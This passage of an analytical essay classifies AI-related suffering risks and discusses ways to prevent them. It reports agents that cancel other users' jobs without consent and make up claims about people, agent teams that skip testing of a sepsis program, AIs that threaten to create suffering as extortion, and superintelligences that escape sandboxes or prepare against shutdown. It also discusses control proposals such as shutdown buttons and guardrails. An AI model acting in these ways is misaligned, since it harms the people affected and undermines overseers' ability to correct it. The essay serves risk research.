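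West answered with the example of quicksort, a very efficient way to sort a list. He is fairly confident that quicksort doesn't suffer, and an algorithm that suffered while it sorted would probably be slower. He doesn't know whether this holds for more complex programs, but he doubts that anyone should be 90% sure that it doesn't hold. Buhler conceded that suffering might be an inefficient way to motivate a program, but he thinks it could still be useful for other purposes, such as experiments that need subjects who can feel. West has also become more worried since 2017, and suggests that the most efficient paperclip maximiser might be one that is "really sad about the lack of paperclips".

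West mainly argues about whether the future will contain more good than bad, and he points out that the bad could outweigh the good only if most computation involved suffering. An s-risk requires a far smaller share. If the share of minds that suffer fell a thousandfold while the number of minds grew a trillionfold, there would be a billion times as many suffering minds. West could be right about the future as a whole and the s-risk would still happen.

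His argument also depends on timing, because meat without animals has to become cheaper and better before people switch. If a careless government, or an AI with the same values, locked in factory farming the year before that happened, it might see no need to change. Even then, a government that cared only about cost would presumably take the cheaper option.

Cheaper alternatives that avoid suffering would not satisfy people who want to cause it. A technologically mature civilisation would have more control and fewer accidents, so deliberate harm might make up more of the harm that remains. The essay on fanaticism gives this as a reason to worry about what powerful people want for its own sake.

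### Would people think better of it?

Some philosophers hope that humanity will go through a "long reflection", a period of careful thought about its values before it makes irreversible decisions about the universe. This might work well against carelessness. Many people who eat factory-farmed meat already say they oppose cruelty to animals, so a person who thought it through might give up either the meat or the opposition to cruelty. In the discussion under West's essay, a commenter guessed that conservationists would give up spreading wildlife if they became convinced that it caused more suffering than happiness.

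Reflection is less likely to correct cruel aims than careless ones. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* discusses sadism and fanaticism. A sadist's enjoyment of hurting people doesn't come from a factual mistake, so more facts won't cure him. A fanatic may believe that punishing unbelievers is good, and a thousand years of study might only make him more certain. Fanatics may also refuse to reflect at all, since they think they already know the answer.

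People who are neither cruel nor careless may still disagree about what is good. Forethought's *Better Futures* examines whether reflection after the arrival of human-level AI would lead most people to aim at what is good, and includes an argument against expecting this. Its discussion of how easily a good future could go wrong begins with moral catastrophes already under way.

Someone would also need to protect the long reflection, because a fanatical state that held even part of the world could use that period to build an army.

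### What developers tell their models

Some of the rules that AI companies have begun to publish for their models address cruel principals directly. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 explains that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for torture, persecution or mass surveillance.

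Such rules could matter a great deal if the best AI came only from companies that followed them. But a government that trains its own model can write its own rules, and anyone with a copy of a model can train it further. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot.

Developers have written less about careless harm. Anthropic's constitution does ask Claude to give weight to the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, which could cover animals and digital minds. But it doesn't tell Claude to refuse ordinary work for a farm, so its effect on factory farming is probably small.

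The companies disagree about digital minds. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly for the model's own welfare, while remaining "highly uncertain" whether models are conscious. In eWeek's *Interview With Microsoft AI CEO About the Danger of Considering AI Conscious*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says of today's models, "It is hollow. There is no pain network." He may be right about these models, but a company that kept the same certainty about later ones would risk the mistake that Fernandez and colleagues consider the worst.

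In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide how Microsoft develops models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) explains that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

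This ordering helps most when the people an AI serves are careless. The lock-in that Leighton and Veldran describe requires an AI that nobody can redirect, whereas an AI that always accepts correction leaves people free to change their minds about chickens or digital workers. The rule doesn't make people change their minds, and it doesn't help the animals while people are deciding.

Ranking human control first helps against a cruel principal only if someone else can control the AI. A dictator would welcome an AI that accepts every correction he makes. He would find it harder to carry out his aims if a parliament and a court could also order the AI to stop, or if they had equally good AI of their own.

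## Which AI scenarios fit no single class?

Rival AIs might restrain a dictator, but they could also fight each other, even if each did exactly what its principal wanted. Such a conflict is hard to classify because no AI has unintended goals, no near miss has occurred, and the principals may be neither cruel nor careless.

The case for worrying about conflict between AIs comes from game theory and the study of human wars. Some 2026 experiments tested how groups of AI agents behave, though in much milder situations.

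### Why rational parties fight

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that, because war is wasteful, under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. It gives essentially two reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one: they have private information that they gain by misrepresenting, or they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain.

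In an example with invented numbers, two AIs serve different countries and must divide 100 star systems. In a war, each side would lose the equivalent of 10 systems, and the winner would take all 100. If each had an even chance of winning, each could expect 50 − 10 = 40 systems from a war, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40 to war.

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak and would win a war 30% of the time, and a 20% chance that B is strong and would win 70% of the time. A weak B would expect 20 systems from a war and a strong B would expect 60, and each will accept an offer of that many.

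| A's offer to B | If B is weak (80%) | If B is strong (20%) | Systems A can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 systems | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |
| 20 systems | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A can expect 20 | 68 |

A does better with the low offer, although it leads to war one time in five. If B is strong, the war leaves A with 20 systems and B with 60 on average, when a division of 30 and 70 would have been better for both. B can't avoid this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would announce the same thing.

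The commitment problem can cause a war even if A knows exactly how strong B is. Suppose B is weak today but will be strong next year, when it can renegotiate and demand 60 systems, leaving A with 40. If A attacks now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. Both sides would prefer a deal that gives B 35 systems forever, since A would keep 65 and a war now would leave B with only 20. But nothing would hold B to that deal next year, so A attacks.

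*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a human's. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) adds another cause, incompatible commitments. A might commit to accepting no fewer than 60 systems because it expects B to give way. If B has done the same, they need 120 systems in total, but there are only 100.

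### Would AIs be better at making peace?

AIs might be able to solve some of these problems in ways that states can't. Clifton suggests that an AI could let its opponent inspect copies of it, or that two AIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Copies of both AIs could also inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires, so that neither side reveals its weaknesses. If such copies could suffer, though, this way of making peace might harm them.

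AIs may become able to start destructive wars before they can do any of this. An AI that paused to make itself easier to inspect might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Openness doesn't prevent incompatible commitments, because an AI may have to commit before it knows what others will do. Clifton warns that a greater ability to make credible commitments could even worsen conflict by encouraging AIs to commit to carrying out threats.

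Some AIs might also be less averse to fighting. If developers select the AIs that score best relative to their opponents, an AI can benefit from lowering its own score if it lowers a rival's by more. Evolutionary theorists have proposed similar explanations for spite in animals. In the example with even odds, suppose A counts each system that B fails to get as a gain worth half a system. A would then need about 47 systems, instead of 40, to prefer peace, and the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war would shrink by a third.

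*The polarity problem* argues that worlds with several AGIs tend to be safer than worlds with one. It addresses AI safety in general, and the comparison is harder for suffering because a single dominant AI has nobody to threaten, but nobody can restrain it if its goals are bad.

### Suffering as a threat

A war between machines might destroy only machines. Conflict is more likely to lead to an s-risk if one side threatens to cause suffering.

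Suppose B's country cares about suffering, and A threatens to create enormous numbers of minds in agony unless B hands over 20 star systems. Running the minds would take only two systems' worth of A's computing, and B's country would give up 50 systems to prevent it. If B believes the threat and hands over the systems, nobody suffers. But B may have bound itself never to give in, to discourage extortion, and A may have bound itself to carry out its threats so that others believe them. Each policy makes sense on its own, but together they lead to the suffering, which might horrify even A's own country.

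The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AIs in conflict may create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake. But someone trying to extort a paperclip maximiser would threaten its paperclips, because it doesn't care about suffering.

One proposed safeguard is a surrogate goal. Developers would design an AI to take a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to what its principal cares about. An extorter could then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same concessions, and if bargaining failed, it would carry out the harmless threat. This requires the extorter to believe that the AI takes such threats seriously and to have no separate reason to prefer suffering, as a spiteful extorter might.

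Existing classifications place such threats differently. Gloor treats warfare between superintelligences as something uncontrolled AIs do, and Sotala and Gloor put extortion under mind crime. Leighton and Veldran list suffering as a "conflict strategy" under uncontrolled AI with flawed values. But in my example, A is under its country's control, and the country's values may be fairly decent.

 

If a government itself ordered the threat, it would be misusing AI. But Leighton and Veldran list inflicting suffering for deterrence under misaligned AI. The same threat could therefore belong to any of their three classes.

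Conflict between faithful AIs probably deserves its own class, because it needs a remedy other than correcting the AIs' goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AIs that try to do what their overseers want could still get into conflicts their overseers would never have endorsed. If such an AI already had the right goals, it would need to bargain better, or to understand how its overseers want it to bargain.

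### What groups of AI agents do today

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a file system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both.

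To save money, the teams tended to accept more missed sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of building a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

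Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was harming patients or try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the recommender. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

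A team of agents building a workforce of digital minds could fail in the same way if each agent finishes its own part and none checks whether the workers suffer. Incidental suffering could then arise even if each agent, working alone, would have prevented it.

The agents in that study shared a goal, so they had little to bargain over. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user, and the users competed for something scarce. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent served everyone. Larger teams often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

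Some agents also behaved badly towards each other. Those running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. When agents arranged group meals and trips, more than half of the runs with Claude models included made-up claims about people.

Much of the trouble, however, looked more like poor organisation than hostility. Agents often placed the group's order before reading the others' messages. When the software made them read first, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request at stake, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without that change. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent without the better instructions achieved 84.3%.

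Similar agents can also fail because they think alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two roads. When they all received the same forecast of what the others would do, average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

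These experiments support the claim that well-behaved agents can produce bad results together. They are weak evidence about war or extortion, since none of them gave agents a chance to profit from threatening to create suffering. However, Paliskara and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a "turf war". Some of the best fixes also depended on someone who could appoint a leader or change the software for everyone, and two rival states would have nobody in that position.

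### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control of the world without any AI seizing it. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a fictional story in which companies adopt software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human workers can't compete. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms begin to trade mainly with each other, until they no longer need anything from people. Life improves at first, so people don't agree on when to stop. By the time the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

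The software learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, so at first it did roughly what its owners wanted. No single AI rebelled, and no owner planned the result. Leighton and Veldran list gradual disempowerment under misaligned AI, which fits the end of this scenario better than the beginning. The bad incentives among Sotala and Gloor's preventable outcomes are a closer match, but Sotala and Gloor were describing a world that superintelligence might rescue, and in this scenario the AI systems are the competitors.

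Critch and Russell's story ends with humanity's existence in danger, not with astronomical suffering. For it to become an s-risk, the companies would also have to use workers that can suffer, or keep expanding something like factory farming. Competition might push them towards either if it were cheaper.

The closest real case they mention is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated systems can cause harm that no one firm intended, but it was sudden and brief, while the story depends on a change too slow for people to agree that it is happening.

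### When AIs are the victims

An AI can be a victim whatever other AIs are doing. Suffering subroutines are victims of the AI that built them, Emma would be a victim of the engineers who adjust her, and minds that an AI creates as a threat would be victims of a conflict between other parties. An AI that suffered while faithfully carrying out its principal's orders would be both victim and instrument.

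Adding "victim" to a list of AI's roles would make the classes overlap. It makes more sense to ask separately who suffers, as Baumann suggests. The answer matters because digital victims may need different protection. An investigator can visit a farm and see that animals are suffering, but may not be able to tell from a computer's activity whether anything in it is in pain.

### The same harm under several headings

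Leighton and Veldran list factory farming under both human misuse and uncontrolled AI with flawed values, as they do digital suffering.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because their classes are kinds of causes and the same harm can have different causes, just as a house fire can start from arson or faulty wiring. A farm run by AI, like the company with digital workers, changes class when people can no longer stop the AI.

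Some scenarios fit no single class because control comes in degrees. Suppose a food company's directors formally approve every decision its AI makes, but they no longer understand the decisions, and the company would go bankrupt if they rejected them. One could call this misuse, because the directors could reject a decision, or uncontrolled AI, because they never will. A company might move from one class to the other over ten years without anyone noticing when it happened.

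### How general classifications of AI risk cope

Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. They use a decision tree, in which each answer leads either to a type of risk or to another question:

- Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
- Did its creators expect a major effect on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
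- Did they expect a substantial risk of harm? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
- Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
- Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization, and if so, Type 6, state weaponization.

Every harm from AI falls into some class, because each question used to sort harms has only two answers. Critch and Russell point out that covering every harm doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover them all.

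*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 classifications. It codes each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the AI's release, with an "other" option for each question. About 21% of the coded risks have "other" as the cause, either because the source was ambiguous or because the harm came from humans and AI interacting.

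The cases above would come out roughly like this:

| Case | Critch and Russell | AI Risk Repository (entity; intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful AIs of rival countries carry out threats | Type 1, or Type 6 if states deploy them for war | Other; intentional |
| Automated companies gradually stop serving people | Type 1 | Other; unintentional |
| A sign error makes an AI torture people | Type 3 | AI; unintentional |
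| An AI built to help people makes paperclips instead | Type 3 | AI; unintentional |
| A company knows its digital workers suffer and carries on | Type 4 | Human; intentional |
| A dictator orders an AI to torture prisoners | Type 6 | Human; intentional |

Both schemes put the sign error and the paperclips in the same class, because in each case the builders meant well and the result was terrible, but the difference between those results matters greatly to anyone worried about suffering. The repository also counts any expected result of pursuing a goal as intentional, so it doesn't separate a company that tolerates suffering from a dictator who wants it. Critch and Russell do separate them, but their first question puts a war between two countries' AIs in the same type as a stock market crash, unless one treats the war as a military use of AI.

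Neither scheme has a category specifically for s-risks. Critch and Russell's conclusion mentions harm to individuals, large-scale harm to society and human extinction, but nothing worse than extinction. An s-risk caused by AI could still fit one of their types if animals and digital minds count as part of society. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository doesn't record how severe or likely risks are, and s-risks are defined by their severity.

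The repository also sorts risks by subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists 24 subjects, including loss of human agency, AI welfare and rights, and risks from interactions among multiple AIs. None is specifically about s-risks or animals. Only 3% of the classifications that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover AI welfare, and 7% cover multi-agent risks, so few people have tried to classify the cases that are hardest to place.

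### A grid of mechanism and role

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* takes a different approach and describes each risk along seven dimensions. One of them, polarity, records whether the harm comes from a single agent or from interactions in which nobody can trace it to one agent. S-risks can be treated in a similar way, by asking both how the suffering comes about and what part advanced AI plays. Combining Baumann's three mechanisms with four possible roles gives twelve cells:

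| | AI as cause | AI as instrument | AI as preventer | AI absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidental** | A paperclip maximiser builds workers that suffer | An obedient AI staffs a company with suffering workers because they are cheap | Rival firms overwork brain copies, and a humane superintelligence could stop them | People spread wildlife to other planets without advanced AI |
| **Agential** | An AI that became spiteful in training torments its rivals | A dictator has a loyal AI punish his enemies forever | Sadists rule their own planets, and a superintelligence could enforce a ban on torture | A fanatical state punishes copies of its enemies' minds using ordinary computers |
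| **Natural** | Empty | Empty | Animals suffer on distant planets, and a superintelligence could help them | Animals suffer on distant planets that nobody can reach |

Two cells are empty by definition, because suffering that an AI causes or helps to cause isn't natural. The last two columns overlap, because any case in which AI is absent could move to the preventer column if someone built an AI able to intervene.

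Suffering that an AI creates as a threat is agential, because the AI creates it on purpose, even if it would rather not. Its column is less clear. A is its country's instrument, but the country may never have asked for the threat, and the suffering happens only because B had committed to not giving in. The automated companies are similarly hard to place in the incidental row, since they begin as their owners' instruments and end up as a cause. A fifth column for harm that arises between agents would hold both cases. Preventing that harm would require work on treaties, market rules and how AIs bargain, as well as on each AI's goals.

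## How could advanced AI prevent vast suffering?

An AI could prevent vast suffering by ruling the world and forbidding it, or by serving as a tool for people who want to prevent it. Its builders could also design it to fail safely, so that losing control of it would cause less suffering than it otherwise might. Sotala and Gloor's title calls superintelligence a possible "cure" for suffering risks. That word could cover all three approaches, but they depend on very different things going right. Nearly all the evidence is argument, apart from some 2026 experiments on how language models respond to threats.

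### A ruler that forbids it

Some changes that nearly everyone would welcome never happen because nobody gains by going first. Sotala and Gloor borrow an example from the blogger Scott Alexander: every country could halve its military and spend the savings on infrastructure, but a country that did this alone would be vulnerable to its neighbours. Rival firms might overwork digital minds for the same reason, even if no firm wanted to hurt anybody. An AI ruler that nobody could defy could forbid firms from doing this.

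The argument for making a superintelligence this ruler has five premises:

1. Left to itself, the world could drift into vast suffering through competition, cruelty or neglect.
2. A singleton could stop nearly all of it.
3. A superintelligence is the likeliest way for a singleton to form soon.
4. The superintelligence would want to stop the suffering.
5. It would go on wanting this for as long as it ruled.

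Sotala and Gloor argue for the first four and leave the fifth implicit. They claim only that a superintelligence with suitable values might do this.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and change which kinds of people or organisations multiply. If anxious brain copies worked fastest, for instance, firms would make more of them, but a singleton could tax or ban those copies until calm ones took over. Bostrom suggests that a ruling superintelligence might be almost undetectable from day to day and enforce only a few background conditions. But to enforce a ban on creating minds in agony, it would have to know what every large computer was running. It also couldn't help animals on planets it could never reach.

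Bostrom suggests that AI could create a singleton quickly because a group with a decisive lead could stop everyone else from catching up. He also warns that trying to create one by force could be costly and dangerous if other groups had significant power.

The premise about the AI's values is the weakest, because a ruling AI would need better values than most people have. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that human values would be enough, since an AI with them might share people's indifference to digital minds, or be eager to fill space with living things without doing much for the miserable ones.

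A similar argument about extinction has a similar gap. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning in debates about AI risk, records five speakers who argue that superintelligence could deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. They conclude that AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. That conclusion depends on AI wanting to save people as well as being able to.

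### Trusting it before testing it

A singleton strong enough to prevent almost any s-risk could also cause one. Bostrom writes that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket". If it is badly run, it has no better-run neighbours whose inventions and example might encourage reform. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason, but a bad one could choose not to.

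Whether creating a singleton would reduce expected suffering depends on how likely it is to be a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that a world without a singleton has a 10% chance of ending in an s-risk, that a good singleton would remove that chance, and that a bad one would make an s-risk certain. If an s-risk involved the same amount of suffering with or without a singleton, creating a singleton would reduce expected suffering as long as the chance of a bad one was below 10%. But a bad singleton might use all its resources to cause something terrible. If the result was 100 times as much suffering, the chance of a bad singleton would have to be below 0.1%.

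In aviation, the accepted probability of catastrophic failure is below one in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is that safe, and according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), we are still far from being able to measure the risks of AI that precisely. Aircraft makers can also learn from each crash, but a singleton might take power only once.

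Testing the AI beforehand would help, but perhaps not enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses simple mathematical models of alignment tests and finds that catastrophic outcomes remain possible under a wide class of them, even when the researchers in the model can enforce strong guarantees. This shows that an AI could pass such a test and still be catastrophic, but not that this is likely.

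People also could not count on correcting the AI later. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways to restrain an existing superintelligence, such as relying on its need for human help to get resources, or switching it off. It finds them unpromising because a superintelligence could probably get resources without us and would prepare for attempts to shut it down.

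People might also have to decide in a hurry. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala imagines people facing some other threat of extinction, who might switch on an AI they don't fully trust because they expect to die otherwise. He thinks this could be a mistake if there is a sizeable chance the AI would cause an s-risk.

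### A tool for people who want to help

AI could help prevent vast suffering without being given control of the world. An AI that only detects suffering, or checks whether others are keeping their promises, could leave the decisions to people.

The suffering assessments that Leighton and Veldran recommend would require a way to detect suffering. The pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues found in 25 language models might be a start, since an inspector could check whether it was active in a company's digital workers. But pain might look different in a mind that had never learned from human writing. A company could also use training to remove the signal from its digital workers without reducing their suffering.

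A detector of suffering would be just as useful to someone who wanted suffering. A sadistic ruler could use it to confirm that his prisoners were in as much pain as he had ordered. A farmer could use software that recognises distress in chickens either to treat the birds or to crowd them further.

Laws could prohibit some of these uses. The Center for Reducing Suffering has published proposals to ban certain kinds of AI-assisted factory farming and to amend the European Union's AI Act so that mandatory risk assessments cover animals' wellbeing. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already recognises animals as sentient beings and requires governments to pay full regard to their welfare in policies on technological development. The proposals would apply this principle to AI, although it has not ended factory farming in Europe.

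AI could also help people replace harmful practices. If it speeds up research into growing meat without animals, cruelty might become uneconomical sooner, as West hopes. But AI can also make factory farming cheaper, so the outcome depends largely on whether the price of meat grown without animals falls faster than the price of factory-farmed meat.

Bostrom imagines an agreement based on a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. If they can check who is complying, joining may be in everyone's interest, and the code could spread without a ruler to impose it. For instance, countries could agree to sell computer chips only to countries that ban the use of digital workers that suffer. AI inspectors could report whether each member kept the ban without revealing anything else about its computers. Bostrom would count a world that followed such a code closely enough as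 a singleton, even with no machine in charge. The code would attract outsiders only if its followers had something the outsiders wanted. Fanatics could use the same method to spread a code that rewarded persecution.

Wild animals might benefit most from better forecasting. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, future people might leave wild animals to suffer because they don't care, have other priorities, or are afraid of making things worse. AI could help with the last of these. Vaccinating rabbits against a painful disease, for example, might increase their numbers so much that more of them starve. With a good enough forecast, people could know whether to distribute contraceptives along with the vaccine.

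If people tend to discount suffering that they can't prevent, support for helping wild animals should also grow as helping becomes possible. But some people value untouched nature for its own sake and would object however good the forecasts were. Helping animals on other planets would also require settling space, which would give people the chance to create suffering there. The Center therefore prefers making future settlers more willing to help to encouraging settlement for the animals' sake.

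### Fallback goals

Developers could design an AI to fail safely in case they make a mistake. Sotala and Gloor argue that it seems much easier to give an AI goals that only rule out terrible futures than to get every detail of human values right. For instance, the AI's objective could be to give people time to work out what they want from it.

They also suggest fallback goals, which Gloor had earlier called backup goals. The AI would pursue an ambitious main goal, and a simpler one would take over if the main goal failed certain safety criteria. People with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and the fallback would have to take over at the right moment.

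In a near miss, it could be hard to get an AI to switch to its fallback at the right time. If it is supposed to switch when most minds are unhappy, but its idea of happiness is wrong, it will count miserable minds as happy and never switch. The criterion for switching has to depend on something the error hasn't affected, such as whether people outside the project have approved the AI's plans.

Choosing the goal is also hard. An AI with the goal of reducing suffering could achieve it by killing everything that can suffer, which is one of Leighton and Veldran's scenarios. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows more generally that, under certain conditions, virtually any goal defined by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough. In the same model, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount makes it both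 safe and useful.

If Gloor is right about the paperclip protector, even an AI with a modest goal may not be safe. A fallback therefore probably needs to limit the resources the AI may use as well as its goals.

Sotala and Gloor also object to a fallback goal of reducing suffering because, in a world with several superintelligences, the others could create suffering to coerce the one with that goal.

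### Deflecting threats

Advanced AI could prevent some suffering by using surrogate goals, which direct threats towards something harmless. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build such goals into language models (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026). In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements, so that she can threaten to burn the money instead.

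One study used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, to test whether models reacted to both in the same way. Explaining to a model that it should treat the two alike worked much less well than two other methods. The first was fine-tuning, which was tested on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The second used three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version. The separation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in, which would give the person making the threat a reason to go back to ordinary threats.

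The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Fine-tuning and simple instructions sometimes changed a model's behaviour a lot in situations unrelated to threats.

Even if Alice believes that Bob's agent really cares about burned money, the two threats are equally good for her, so she might still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention fixing this by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to harmful threats. But this could backfire if Alice hasn't understood the arrangement and makes a harmful threat anyway. Their scenarios are also very different from a threat to torture trillions of digital minds, where a small difference in how the AI reacts could matter enormously.

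Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk announced plans to turn its proposals for such changes into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026. It also studies how malicious traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models and how to steer models away from them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes measuring the properties that make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks. Keeping malicious traits out of AI systems could limit the damage if alignment fails, because an AI with the wrong goals but no spite has one less reason to hurt anyone.

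### An AI that wants to be off

Switching off an AI would stop it from building workers or running simulations that might suffer, but most goals give an AI a reason to stay on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines an unusual solution, which others had also proposed, of making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice.

He imagines the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a button that shuts the AI down. An AI that isn't dangerous can't reach the button, so it does its work. A more capable one escapes the inner sandbox and presses it. The designers could also set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits, so that an AI that gained uncontrolled access to the internet could still turn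 itself off.

Suppose, to simplify, that ability comes in levels, that AIs become dangerous at level 8, and that level 5 is enough to leave the inner sandbox. Developers try a level 4 AI, which works as normal, and then a level 6 AI, which shuts itself down. They take the warning and never build a level 9. Conitzer proves a version of this result, and his assumptions show how it could fail:

- The developers might overlook a dangerous ability that doesn't help the AI escape.
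- They might jump straight from level 4 to level 9.
- The AI might escape and not press the button, perhaps because training gave it some other goal.
- The developers might respond to the shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and carrying on.

The last of these seems especially likely if companies are competing, since the AI that shuts itself down would be their most capable one. Society might also come to depend on an AI that spends years inside the sandbox and then escapes. An AI that aims to be shut off could also do a lot of damage first, for example by blowing up the world or by building other AIs to make sure its shutdown worked.

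For anyone worried about s-risks, the proposal has one advantage over a fallback goal of reducing suffering. A rival trying to extort an AI that wants to be off would threaten to keep it running, and that threat doesn't require anyone to suffer.

Fail-safe designs can also reduce performance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this "safety tax" is high for technical strategies that make AI accept shutdown. Conitzer thinks designers could keep his proposed AI from wasting much time on escape attempts, but he admits that a company might skip the safeguard to gain even a small advantage. For teams that aren't worried about safety, Gloor suggested "dummy goals", which would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure research progress, and would lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent. Good dummy goals are hard to think of. Proving as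 many theorems as possible would meet the first two conditions, but a superintelligence might turn whole planets into computers to do it.

Another approach is to put the safeguard outside the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a guardrail that blocks an AI's proposed action if it is too likely to break the safety rules under at least one plausible interpretation of them. Suppose the rule is "don't cause suffering" and the AI proposes creating a million digital workers. The guardrail might estimate a 1% chance of breaking the rule if only minds like ours can suffer, and a 30% chance if much simpler ones can. With a limit of 5%, it would block the plan, even if the simpler minds probably can't suffer. This caution is appropriate when nobody knows which minds can suffer. But if the plausible interpretations included the view that almost any program might suffer,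 the guardrail would block nearly everything.

### Why prevention doesn't belong on a list of causes

Calling AI the cause or instrument of suffering describes how the suffering comes about, while calling it the preventer describes what might stop suffering that comes from somewhere else. These categories can overlap, just as many house fires would be counted twice if they were sorted into those started by cigarettes, those started by faulty wiring and those firefighters could have put out.

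Sotala and Gloor's two lists have this problem. A good superintelligence that took power first could prevent a paperclip maximiser from building suffering workers, so those workers, like nearly every s-risk, also belong among the preventable outcomes. The outcomes on the preventable list are actually alike in that no superintelligence causes them. The lists suited their purpose, but they don't divide s-risks by source.

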